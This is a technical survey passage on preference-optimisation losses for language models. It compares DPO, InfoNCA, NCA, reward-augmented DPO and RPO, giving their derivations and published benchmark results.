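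| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 |

DPO brought larger gains than the RLVR stage on mathematics, programming and chat, though a longer RLVR run later raised the AIME score to 78.1. DPO made the model worse at following precise instructions, by more than the usual variation between runs, but RLVR more than reversed the drop. The developers found that RLVR helped more after DPO than directly after SFT. DPO therefore prepared the model for reinforcement learning, although Rafailov and colleagues had proposed it as a replacement.

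Tülu 3 and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, use the same order of stages. Researchers in 2026 still use it when they need a realistic training process to study. *WildTrace*, which tests methods for detecting a model's training data, reran all three stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 recipe but left out reinforcement learning, using 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

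These recipes all come from one family of open models. *Olmo 3* notes that most open reasoning models use only some of the three stages, and that OpenThoughts3 and S1 used SFT alone. DPO is therefore a standard option in published recipes of 2025 and 2026, most often as a middle stage, but not every recipe includes it.

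## Contrasting scored responses: InfoNCA and NCA

The InfoNCA and NCA losses use the scores that DPO discards, and they accept any number of responses per prompt. Chen and colleagues derived both from noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by training a classifier.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Many statistical models give each item x a positive number that shows only how probable x is relative to other items. Turning these numbers into probabilities requires dividing each one by their sum over every possible item, which is impractical for text or images. In 2010, Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed a way to avoid computing this sum by training a classifier to distinguish real samples from "noise", meaning samples from a known distribution q. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes this as "learning by comparison".

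If half of the mixture is real, the probability that x is a real sample is p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p is the unknown distribution. A classifier that gives x an 80% chance of being real therefore implies that p(x) is four times the known q(x). The normalising sum becomes one more parameter to fit. Training also tends to be stable. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) points out that the gradient contains a ratio that is always below one, whereas the corresponding ratio in importance sampling has no upper limit.

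A multi-class version trains the classifier to find one real sample among several noise samples. The normalising sum is the same for every candidate, so it cancels. This helps with conditional models such as language models, whose distribution, and therefore normalising sum, changes with the prompt. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) describes a ranking objective of this kind that gives consistent estimates for conditional models. The best-known loss of this type is InfoNCE, which OpenAI used to train CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

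Chen and colleagues treat π* as the target distribution and π_ref as the noise distribution. Nobody can sample from π*, but the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/α)/Z(x). A response's score therefore indicates how likely it is to have come from π* rather than π_ref.

### InfoNCA: one response among K

Imagine K responses to a prompt, one drawn from π* and the rest from π_ref, in random order. If response i is the one from π*, the probability of the whole set is π*(y_i|x) times the product of π_ref(y_j|x) over the others. This equals π*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) times the product of π_ref over all K responses. That product is the same whichever response came from π*, so it cancels, and so does Z(x). The probability that response i is the one from π* is

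w_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α).

These w_i are the soft labels, the correct answers to the classification task. The model's own answers come from the same formula with π_θ in place of π*:

p_i = exp(r_θ(x,y_i)) / Σ_j exp(r_θ(x,y_j)).

The InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two, −Σ_i w_i log p_i.

The derivation assumes that one response comes from π*, but such a response is unavailable in real data. Chen and colleagues instead draw all K responses from π_ref and weight each by π*/π_ref, estimating Z(x) from the same responses. This gives exactly the loss above.

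At the optimum, r_θ(x,y) = r(x,y)/α + C(x), where C(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. InfoNCA therefore fixes only the differences between implicit rewards. In the running example at α = 1, A's implicit reward should end up 1 above B's and 8 above D's.

DPO is a limiting case. With K = 2 and α approaching zero, the better response's label goes to 1 and the other's to 0, so the loss becomes

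−log [exp(r_θ(x,y_w)) / (exp(r_θ(x,y_w)) + exp(r_θ(x,y_l)))] = −log σ(r_θ(x,y_w) − r_θ(x,y_l)),

which is the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it from the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, while this derivation makes no assumption about how people choose.

### NCA: one response at a time

NCA uses the original two-class task. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a single response comes from π* or π_ref. The probability that it came from π* is π*/(π* + π_ref). Replacing π* with π_θ gives σ(log(π_θ/π_ref)), which is σ(r_θ) when β = 1. Weighting samples from π_ref as before leads to the loss

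−Σ_i [w_i log σ(r_θ(x,y_i)) + (1/K) log σ(−r_θ(x,y_i))].

The first term of NCA's loss raises each implicit reward with a weight that depends on the response's score, and the second lowers them all with equal weight. The two terms balance at r_θ(x,y_i) = ln(K·w_i), which gives each response its own target. This target is above zero when w_i exceeds 1/K, which holds for the best response unless all the scores tie. InfoNCA, by contrast, allows the best response to become less probable as long as the others fall further.

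The table works through the running example at α = 1. The last column assumes β = 1.

| Response | Score | Soft label w | NCA's target for r_θ | Change in probability at that target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.730 | 1.07 | × 2.9 |
| B | 8 | 0.268 | 0.07 | × 1.07 |
| C | 3 | 0.002 | −4.93 | × 0.007 |
| D | 1 | 0.0002 | −6.93 | × 0.001 |

B stays almost where it was, whereas DPO would lower its probability whenever the pair was A over B.

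### Where the two methods part

The push that training gives to a response's implicit reward is the negative of the loss's derivative with respect to that reward. It is

w_i − p_i for InfoNCA, and
w_i − (w_i + 1/K)·σ(r_θ(x,y_i)) for NCA.

At the start of training every r_θ is zero, so p_i is 1/K and σ(r_θ) is one half. InfoNCA's push is then w_i − 1/K, and NCA's is half of that. For A, B, C and D, InfoNCA's pushes are +0.480, +0.018, −0.248 and −0.250. The two methods start in the same direction, and doubling NCA's learning rate would make their first steps identical under plain gradient descent.

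InfoNCA and NCA differ once all the implicit rewards drift together. Suppose the differences between the four rewards are exactly right, but each reward is 3 below NCA's target, so that A's reward is −1.93. InfoNCA's pushes are then zero and its training stops. NCA still pushes A upwards with a strength of 0.605, about two and a half times its starting strength, and B with a strength of 0.242.

With preference pairs and α approaching zero, NCA's loss becomes

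−log σ(r_θ(x,y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r_θ(x,y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r_θ(x,y_l)).

With preference pairs, NCA moves the chosen response's reward toward a target of ln 2, about 0.69, and lowers the rejected response's reward without limit, though ever more slowly. DPO does not limit how high the chosen response's reward can rise.

### Two gaps between theory and practice

The theorems treat r_θ as the plain log-ratio, so β = 1. In practice, Chen and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by β and use α = β = 0.01 by default. InfoNCA's optimum is then proportional to π_ref·exp(r/(αβ)), a far sharper distribution than π*, and NCA's targets become impossible to meet exactly. If A, B, C and D were the only possible responses and equally probable at first, the targets at β = 0.5 would require their probabilities to add up to about 2.4. Both problems are less serious than they sound because training lasts one epoch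 (a single pass over the data) and stops long before the optimum.

At the default α, a one-point gap in score makes one response's label exp(100) times another's, so if the scores stay on their original scale, the best response gets almost the whole label. B and D would then start with the same downward push. The method would still compare the best response with all the others at once, but it would almost ignore how much worse they are.

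The theorems also assume that the responses come from π_ref, whereas UltraFeedback's come from 17 other models. This matters less for InfoNCA, because its target differences depend only on the scores, and in the ideal case other sources do no harm if they cover the same range of responses. NCA's targets, however, depend on which responses are in the set. If the set contains only C and D, C's target at α = 1 is +0.57, so training makes C more probable even though it scored only 3. π* would make C less probable if the model usually writes something better. NCA's protection of the best response in a set therefore helps only when that response is good.

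### Results with scored responses

Chen and colleagues took the SFT model behind Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and trained it on UltraFeedback. They evaluated the result on MT-Bench and the first version of AlpacaEval, and asked people to compare its MT-Bench answers with the DPO model's.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Human win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
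| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93 | – |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62 | – |
| DPO, best response with a random other | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response with each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA leads on both automatic benchmarks. But GPT-4 both scored the training data and judged the benchmarks, so a method that fits GPT-4's scoring more closely would do well on them whether or not people liked its answers. AlpacaEval's first version also doesn't correct for answer length.

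The human comparison is the better check, and it is less favourable. DPO trained on three pairs per prompt won 58.1% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, slightly more than InfoNCA did. All the percentages from the human comparison correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 160, the number of answers in MT-Bench. If there were 160 votes, the sampling error is about eight points either way, so InfoNCA's result is compatible with no advantage over ordinary DPO, and the differences between InfoNCA, NCA and DPO on three pairs are too small to distinguish them.

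Chen and colleagues attribute multi-pair DPO's weaker results to the lack of a guarantee that it reaches π*. At the default α, however, DPO on three pairs starts out much like InfoNCA, since both push A up three times as hard as they push each of B, C and D down. Any real difference must arise later in training, when InfoNCA concentrates on whichever of B, C and D the model rates highest, while DPO still treats each pair separately.

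A further experiment kept the best response and varied how many worse ones accompanied it.

| Method and benchmark | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-Bench | 7.38 | 7.59 | 7.63 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | 90.7 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| NCA, MT-Bench | 7.32 | 7.33 | 7.52 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

With two responses, InfoNCA scores 7.38, almost the same as DPO's 7.34, as expected if the labels are nearly all-or-nothing. Its result improves slightly with a third response and again with a fourth, which supports Chen and colleagues' claim that poor responses are worth keeping. These gains do not show that the sizes of the scores given to the responses matter. In their search over settings, performance depended more on β than on α, the parameter that controls how much those sizes count.

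Both methods need the reference model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the log-ratio with β log π_θ, InfoNCA's MT-Bench score fell from 7.63 to 4.65 and NCA's from 7.52 to 5.82, both below the starting model. Adding an SFT term raised the scores to 7.15 and 6.88. SimPO also omits the reference model, but it divides the log-probability by response length.

### Results on reasoning

Most public datasets contain pairs, and on pairs InfoNCA is the same as DPO, so the remaining question is whether NCA improves on DPO. Chen and colleagues tested this with UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems from *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024). It has about 86,000 problems and 220,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Correctness is determined by reference answers, so there is no judge whose tastes a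 model could learn. Yuan, Cui and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their Eurus models, which had already had SFT on the correct solutions.

| Model | Before | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (8 tests) | 24.5 | 25.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B (8 tests) | 56.3 | 50.1 | – | 57.9 |
| Eurus 7B (12 tests) | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
| Eurus 70B (12 tests) | 57.1 | failed | 58.4 | 59.0 |

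DPO lowered the average score of two models, and the 70B run collapsed as the implicit rewards fell towards minus infinity. NCA raised the average score every time. On Mixtral, NCA scored much higher than DPO on programming problems (62.8 versus 47.6 on HumanEval) and simple math word problems (86.8 versus 67.3 on SVAMP).

The 11-point gain on Mistral 7B is probably the least informative result about preferences, though it looks like the strongest for NCA. That model had not been fine-tuned on UltraInteract's solutions, and NCA also acts as a form of SFT on correct solutions because it makes the chosen response more probable. Ordinary SFT was more effective for this purpose. On the same eight tests, Yuan, Cui and colleagues' figures for Eurus 7B average 51.4 after SFT alone and 51.8 after NCA. Mixtral, which had also had SFT on the correct solutions, gained only 1.6 points from NCA. For a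 model that has already had good SFT, NCA's main benefit seems to be avoiding the damage DPO can do.

On the wider set of twelve tests, Eurus 7B's gains came largely from problems that the model could attempt over several turns. Yuan, Cui and colleagues caution that these gains are partly due to the data, since only the preference stage included multi-turn examples.

They also suggest a reason for DPO's poor results. In open conversation many answers can be good, so training on relative quality is enough. A mathematics problem has few correct solutions and many wrong ones, so if training lowers the probability of the chosen response, it will usually raise the probability of a wrong one. At the end of training, the implicit reward of the chosen responses was highest for KTO, then NCA, then DPO, which matches their order on the 7B tests. However, three methods are too few to establish a rule,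 and the two projects share several researchers, so neither independently confirms the other.

Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, where good responses are rare and staying close to them helps. They think DPO may suit general tasks such as summarising or role-play, where the preferred response is better than the other one but not a model answer. They also suggest NCA when DPO training is unstable. In their search over α and β, DPO sometimes collapsed and NCA did not.

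### Scoring the steps of a solution

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, used these losses to train process reward models, which rate each step of a solution. These ratings help locate errors, but labelling every step is expensive. The paper's method needs only a label for the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) treats models trained this way as a separate, "implicit" category.

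The method sums β log(π_θ/π_ref) over the tokens so far. Because exp(r_θ/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the full solution, averaging it over completions drawn from π_ref gives the same ratio for the part already written. The sum is therefore a kind of forecast of the final reward, and each step's score is the change in the sum over that step. This holds for any loss that uses the implicit reward.

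Yuan, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, and trained the same model on them with four losses. One of these, cross-entropy, was ordinary classification of each solution as right or wrong. Each trained model then chose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by each of three language models, including the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trained models also solved the problems directly.

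| Loss | Accuracy when choosing solutions (%) | Accuracy when solving problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

NCA came close to DPO at scoring solutions and did less damage to the model's own problem-solving, which still fell by almost ten points. The solutions came from the reference model, so a mismatch with other models' writing cannot explain the drop. The researchers had chosen β for scoring, and another value might have preserved more of the model's ability. Even so, NCA does not prevent a model from getting worse at writing solutions while it gets better at ranking them.

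### Image generation

In *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) applied noise-contrastive estimation to models that generate images token by token. Such models usually rely on classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the caption at every token and exaggerates the difference. This improves the image but doubles the computation.

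Guidance of strength s samples from a distribution proportional to p(x|c)·[p(x|c)/p(x)]^s, where x is the image and c the caption. This has the form of π*, with log(p(x|c)/p(x)) as the reward and 1/s as α. Chen, Su and colleagues learn that reward by classification. They shuffle the captions in each training batch, then train the model to raise the probability of each image given its own caption and lower it given a wrong one. Their loss has the same two kinds of term as NCA's.

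This method uses no judge, and shuffling captions produces noise samples from the distribution the theory requires. Chen, Su and colleagues report that after one epoch of training, which took about 1% of the compute used for pretraining, two families of models matched guided sampling with half the compute for generation.

### Later tests of NCA's stability

NCA is available in TRL, a widely used open-source training library, and researchers still use it. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used NCA to train Qwen models on 4,134 pairs of mathematical solutions. Because NCA's loss is a sum of separate terms, one or two for each response, they could estimate how useful each response would be for the next update. Despite NCA's reputation for stability, training on all the pairs produced frequent large spikes in the gradient. Leaving out the less useful pairs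 made the gradient much smoother.

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), who had no part in developing NCA, compared it with DPO on speech in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*. They trained CosyVoice, a model that generates speech as tokens, to prefer expert speech to its own, and measured the word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong. On one test set, the rate was 3.87% before training. With human recordings as the chosen responses, DPO raised it to 4.59% at β = 0.1 and 29.78% at β = 0.01, while with NCA it was 3.76% and 3.67% respectively. At β = 0.1, NCA made 96% of the expert recordings more probable and DPO made none more probable.

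With synthetic expert speech, the order reversed. DPO reduced the error rate to 3.27% and NCA to 3.62%, although DPO again made the expert speech less probable. On a second test set, DPO reduced the error rate from 4.27% to 2.60%, and NCA reduced it to 3.24%. These results come from single runs on one model, and the two methods performed about equally on another speech model. Still, they are evidence against the idea that the chosen response must become more probable for the output to improve.

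Vu and colleagues also measured how far the models trained on synthetic speech had moved from the original model. On expert speech, the KL divergence per token was 0.391 for DPO and 0.018 for NCA, so the same β led to very different amounts of change. Some of NCA's stability may come from smaller updates, which developers could also get from DPO by raising β or stopping training earlier.

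## Putting scores into preference pairs

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning uses every score but never directly penalises a poor response. DPO does penalise the worse response in each pair, but it ignores the scores. When both responses in a pair have scores, the pair contains enough information for both kinds of training, and developers can put the scores in the prompt or in the loss.

### Scores in the prompt

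Zhang and colleagues put the scores in the prompt, in a method called reward-augmented DPO. If g is the requested score and r(x,y) is the judge's score, a response earns the goal-conditioned reward

R(x,y,g) = −(g − r(x,y))².

The reward is zero when the response has exactly the requested score, and it falls as the response misses that score in either direction. Each pair becomes two training examples, one for each of its scores. For A (scored 9) and B (scored 8):

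- when the prompt requests a 9, A earns 0 and B earns −1, so A is the chosen response;
- when the prompt requests an 8, B earns 0 and A earns −1, so B is the chosen response.

The developer runs ordinary DPO on both examples and requests a 10 when the model is in use. Plain DPO trains the model to favor C over D (3 against 1), but here C is preferred only when the prompt requests a 3. The model also learns to write D on request, the same hazard as with Quark's low-scoring groups.

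Reversing the pair makes the model depend on the requested score. Let Δ(g) be A's implicit reward minus B's when the prompt requests g. The loss for the two examples is

−log σ(Δ(9)) − log σ(−Δ(8)).

If the model ignores the score, Δ is the same in both terms, so lowering one term raises the other. The lowest loss the model can then reach is 1.39, at Δ = 0, which is where training starts. With Δ(9) = 1 and Δ(8) = −1, the loss falls to 0.63. By contrast, a model can lower SteerLM's SFT loss while largely ignoring the tags.

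Putting R into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x,g)·exp(−(g − r(x,y))²/β). The exponential factor is a bell curve centred on the requested score. It resembles the p(s|x,y) term in the Bayes formula when the judge's scores vary slightly around r. At β = 1, requesting a 10 favours A over B by a factor of about 20.

However, the training data contain only the order of the rewards. When the prompt requests a 9, A's reward is 1 higher than B's and 64 higher than D's, but the size of the gap does not affect how strongly training favors A, just as in plain DPO.

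### The convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's average goal-conditioned reward at the top score falls short of the best policy's by at most

(1/√N) · [ (√6/4)·(1 + e^B)²·(C² + 1)·ι + KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ].

Here N is the number of pairs after relabelling, and ι grows slowly with the complexity of the set of possible reward functions and with the confidence required. Quadrupling the data roughly halves the bound. Zhang and colleagues contrast this result with earlier theory on goal-conditioned supervised learning, which typically guarantees only local improvement or progress on a lower bound.

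The proof assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward that lies between −B/2 and B/2 and belongs to a known, well-behaved set of functions. It also assumes that the data cover the responses the best policy would write at the top score, and C measures how well they do so. The theorem applies to a version of the method with an added SFT term, whereas the experiments used plain DPO or a label-smoothed variant of it.

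The constant (1 + e^B)² is another problem. With scores from 1 to 10, R ranges from −81 to 0, so B is 81 even after centring, and the constant is around 10⁷⁰. Since the shortfall can never exceed 81, the bound is uninformative for any real dataset. Rescaling R to a range of 1 reduces the constant to about 14. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge would then choose a perfect response over the worst possible one only 73% of the time, while the relabelling always chooses the closer response. The theorem proves convergence for an idealised version of the method and gives no reason to expect the method to beat plain DPO.

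### Results against plain DPO

The main experiments used UltraFeedback with GPT-4's overall scores and started from five finished chat models. One of them, SPPO, is a Gemma-2-9B model already preference-trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and average response lengths in characters.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Augmented DPO | Length, DPO | Length, augmented |
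|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.65 | 18.76 | 25.99 | 1,643 | 2,270 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.93 | 21.46 | 31.17 | 1,797 | 1,789 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.79 | 28.67 | 31.20 | 2,053 | 2,006 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.20 | 50.70 | 59.27 | 1,464 | 1,872 |
| SPPO | 55.60 | 52.75 | 60.97 | 1,544 | 2,543 |

Augmented DPO came first every time. Its lead on Llama 3.1 is only 2.5 points, which could be sampling error on 805 instructions, but the other leads are between 7 and 10 points. The Qwen2 result is the cleanest because its answers did not get longer. SPPO's answers were 65% longer than with plain DPO, and the length correction may not remove all of the benefit of the extra length.

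On Arena-Hard, plain DPO lowered the scores of three of the five models, while augmented DPO raised all five. Gemma scored 42.8 before training, 35.8 after DPO and 43.9 after augmented DPO. The gains from augmented DPO were small except on Qwen2 (24.3 to 30.1) and Llama 3.1 (26.9 to 34.4). On MT-Bench, the two methods scored nearly the same except on SPPO, where augmented DPO was 0.32 higher.

Zhang and colleagues also averaged scores on six academic benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA. Augmented DPO beat plain DPO by 0.5 to 0.9 points on four models but scored slightly lower on Mistral (50.05 against 50.34). On Llama 3.1, the whole gain came from TruthfulQA, which rose from 56.6 to 63.3, while the average of the other five benchmarks fell by 0.3 points. The method mainly changes how judges rate a model's answers and has little effect on knowledge or reasoning.

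Plain DPO is a weak baseline in these experiments because UltraFeedback's responses come from older models, and training on them improved newer models little. In a harder test, the model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, and PairRM, a small ranking model, picked the best and worst. DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 41.8%, and augmented DPO raised it to 48.2%. This 6.4-point gain over a strong baseline is better evidence for the method than the larger gain on Qwen2.

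### Where the gain comes from

Relabelling doubles the number of training examples, which might help by itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues relabelled only half of UltraFeedback's prompts and discarded the rest. Qwen2 still reached 29.56%, far above DPO on all the prompts, so dataset size explains little of Qwen2's gain. Gemma reached only 53.12%, compared with 59.27% for the full augmented dataset and 50.70% for DPO, so most of its gain depended on having all the prompts.

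The argument for the method is that DPO "unlearns" good responses that are paired with slightly better ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability that Qwen2 gave to rejected responses with scores of at least 5 in UltraFeedback's test set. Plain DPO lowered this average substantially, while augmented DPO lowered it only slightly.

However, unlearning does not seem to be the main cause of DPO's lower win rate. In another run, Zhang and colleagues removed the reversed examples in which a high-scoring rejected response becomes the chosen one. These examples should protect responses like B, but without them Qwen2's win rate fell only from 31.17% to 29.36%. Removing the reversed examples for low-scoring responses raised it slightly, to 31.81%.

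The judge's quality also affects how useful the reversed examples are. In the experiment with Llama 3's own responses, one variant used only the chosen response's score and never reversed a pair. With PairRM's rankings, it reached 44.7%, between plain DPO and the full method. With ArmoRM, a much stronger reward model, it reached 48.7%, compared with 42.3% for plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak judge often rejects the better response, and that the reversed example reduces the harm from those errors. They report no run with both ArmoRM and reversed pairs, so their explanation is plausible but incomplete.

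Zhang and colleagues also tried augmented DPO without a judge's scores. They first trained Qwen2 with plain DPO, then scored the same UltraFeedback responses with the trained model's implicit reward, β log(π_DPO/π_Qwen2). Augmented DPO with these scores, starting again from the original Qwen2, reached 32.61%, slightly more than with GPT-4's scores. On Arena-Hard it did slightly worse (28.3 against 30.1). The implicit reward comes from DPO training that used only which response in each pair was better, so the gain cannot depend on information that GPT-4's scores contain and the pairs lack.

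This suggests that much of the improvement comes from conditioning itself. One possible reason is that the reversed pair cancels any part of the update that doesn't depend on the requested score, so the model changes less in unrelated ways. That would also fit the Arena-Hard results, where plain DPO often lowered scores and augmented DPO did not.

The exact scale of the scores matters little. Stretching them linearly to 1 to 100 gave 31.81%, and compressing them to 1 to 5 gave 29.85%. The method can also use several attribute scores instead of one, which makes it a version of SteerLM trained on comparisons.

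### Scores in the loss

Other methods leave the prompt unchanged and adjust how strongly training separates the two responses. If Δ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the DPO loss is −log σ(Δ).

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators how much better the preferred response was. The answer m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They used it in two losses:

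- margin DPO: −log σ(Δ − m);
- scaled DPO: −m · log σ(Δ).

The margin version, which Meta's researchers introduced for reward models, requires a bigger gap for stronger preferences. The scaled version has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the data. Wang and colleagues derived both from losses for reward models, and both scored close to plain DPO on benchmarks.

Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) sets a target for the gap. NVIDIA's researchers first used it to train the chat model Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, according to Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. If d is the difference between the two scores and η is a scaling factor, the loss is

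σ(ηd)·log[σ(ηd)/σ(Δ)] + (1 − σ(ηd))·log[(1 − σ(ηd))/(1 − σ(Δ))].

The formula is the KL divergence between two predictions of which response wins, one from the scores and one from the implicit rewards. It is zero only when Δ = ηd, so at η = 1 the target gaps are the same as InfoNCA's at α = 1. A simpler version uses the squared error, ½(Δ − ηd)², and has the same targets.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes Δ up at the start of training, when Δ is 0, and later, when Δ is 2. The values are calculated with η = 1, assuming an annotator would call A slightly better than B (m = 1) and much better than D (m = 3).

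| Loss | A over B, Δ = 0 | A over D, Δ = 0 | A over B, Δ = 2 | A over D, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin DPO | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Scaled DPO | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| RPO | 0.23 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| RPO, squared | 1.00 | 8.00 | −1.00 | 6.00 |

Margin DPO separates A from B more strongly than plain DPO does, so it does not protect B. Scaled DPO treats the pair A over B exactly as DPO does and gives more weight to the pair A over D. Only the two RPO losses stop widening the gap between A and B once it matches the difference in their scores, and they narrow the gap if it grows too wide.

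### A common framework and its ablations

Sun and colleagues show that many existing losses are cases of RPO that differ in their target gap and in how they measure the distance from it. DPO sets an infinite target gap for every pair. IPO uses squared error and the same finite target for every pair. Conservative DPO, which assumes a fixed share of the labels is wrong, also uses one finite target for every pair. Zhang and colleagues used conservative DPO for Qwen2 and Gemma with that share set to 0.3, which corresponds to a target of about 0.85. SteerLM 2.0 also fits the framework, with a reward built from the attribute model's probabilities.

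SimPO fits it only when its margin γ is zero, and the implied reference model is then not a valid probability distribution. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) instead unifies these methods under ΨPO, the general objective behind IPO. It also treats the margins in IPO and SimPO as constants, so SimPO, like IPO, ignores score gaps.

RPO extends to K responses by comparing two sets of proportions, one computed from the scores and one from the implicit rewards. Apart from a constant, the resulting loss is the InfoNCA loss with η in place of 1/α. An ablation of RPO is therefore also a test of InfoNCA by researchers who did not develop it.

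To measure how well each loss optimises a reward model's scores, Sun and colleagues used the same reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, to score the training responses and evaluate the results. They ran SFT on Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampled several responses from them to each of 120,000 user prompts, and paired the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random. The table gives the share of 1,024 test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the SFT model's. These win rates are not comparable with AlpacaEval's.

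| Method | Responses per prompt | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KTO | 2 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO | 2 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO | 4 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| RPO, squared | 2 | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO, squared | 4 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| RPO, online | 4 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RPO, squared, online | 4 | 77.9 | 78.5 |

The 8B figures are averages of three runs, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.5 points for DPO and RPO. The 70B figures come from single runs. Fitting the score gap did not improve on DPO at either size, although the judge's scores were exact by design. A partial explanation is that Sun and colleagues tuned η between 1 and 100, and a large η makes RPO nearly the same as DPO. But if moderate targets had helped, they should have found them through tuning.

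Results from Zhang and colleagues' own implementation of RPO support the same conclusion. On Llama 3's own responses, RPO reached 40.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, close to plain DPO's 41.8%. On UltraFeedback, Qwen2 scored 20.3% and Gemma 43.1%, both lower than before RPO training. RPO was competing with Zhang and colleagues' own method in that comparison, so poor tuning may explain the two declines.

Using four responses instead of two also made no consistent difference to RPO. Chen and colleagues had found a small benefit with InfoNCA on UltraFeedback, but extra responses from a single model may add less than responses from many models.

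Online training helped more than any change to the loss. Online training with the squared loss is equivalent to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Several 70B runs with the squared loss crashed, while every run with the KL loss remained stable, probably in part because the KL loss limits each response's weight in the update to between −1 and 1.

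The online results depend on access to the true judge. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge in online RPO with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the win rate dropped to 57.3% for the 8B model and 52.9% for the 70B model, well below offline DPO. The learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. Developers who have only human preference pairs also lack access to the true judge.

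Repeating offline training was a safer way to get much of the same benefit. In each round, the 70B model wrote new responses, the true judge scored them, and the latest model became the new π_ref. The model's win rate rose from 75.9% after one round of offline RPO to 85.2% after two and 90.3% after three, compared with 90.1% after three rounds of online RPO. The 8B model also improved with plain DPO, from 68.0% to 83.0% over three rounds. Each round requires new judgements, so developers who rely on human annotators have to pay them each time.

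## What ratings and comparisons tell us about annotators

Sun and colleagues found no benefit from fitting score gaps even though their scores were exact. Scores from people are less dependable, because one annotator's 3 may mean the same as another's 5, and the same annotator may be stricter on some days. If scores contain no usable information beyond the order of the responses, writing them into the prompt or the loss only adds noise.

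### What each method needs from a score

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning depends most on consistent ratings. The model receives the score as text, so a 9 has to mean the same thing regardless of the annotator or the prompt. The SFT loss does not correct for a lenient annotator or an easy prompt.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another for the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores, r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l), so adding the same amount to both scores has no effect. DPO usually has one preference label per pair, which shows which response was preferred but not by how much.

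InfoNCA also uses the size of the difference between scores, so a two-point gap has to mean about the same difference in quality on every prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt still has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each soft label w_i by the same factor.

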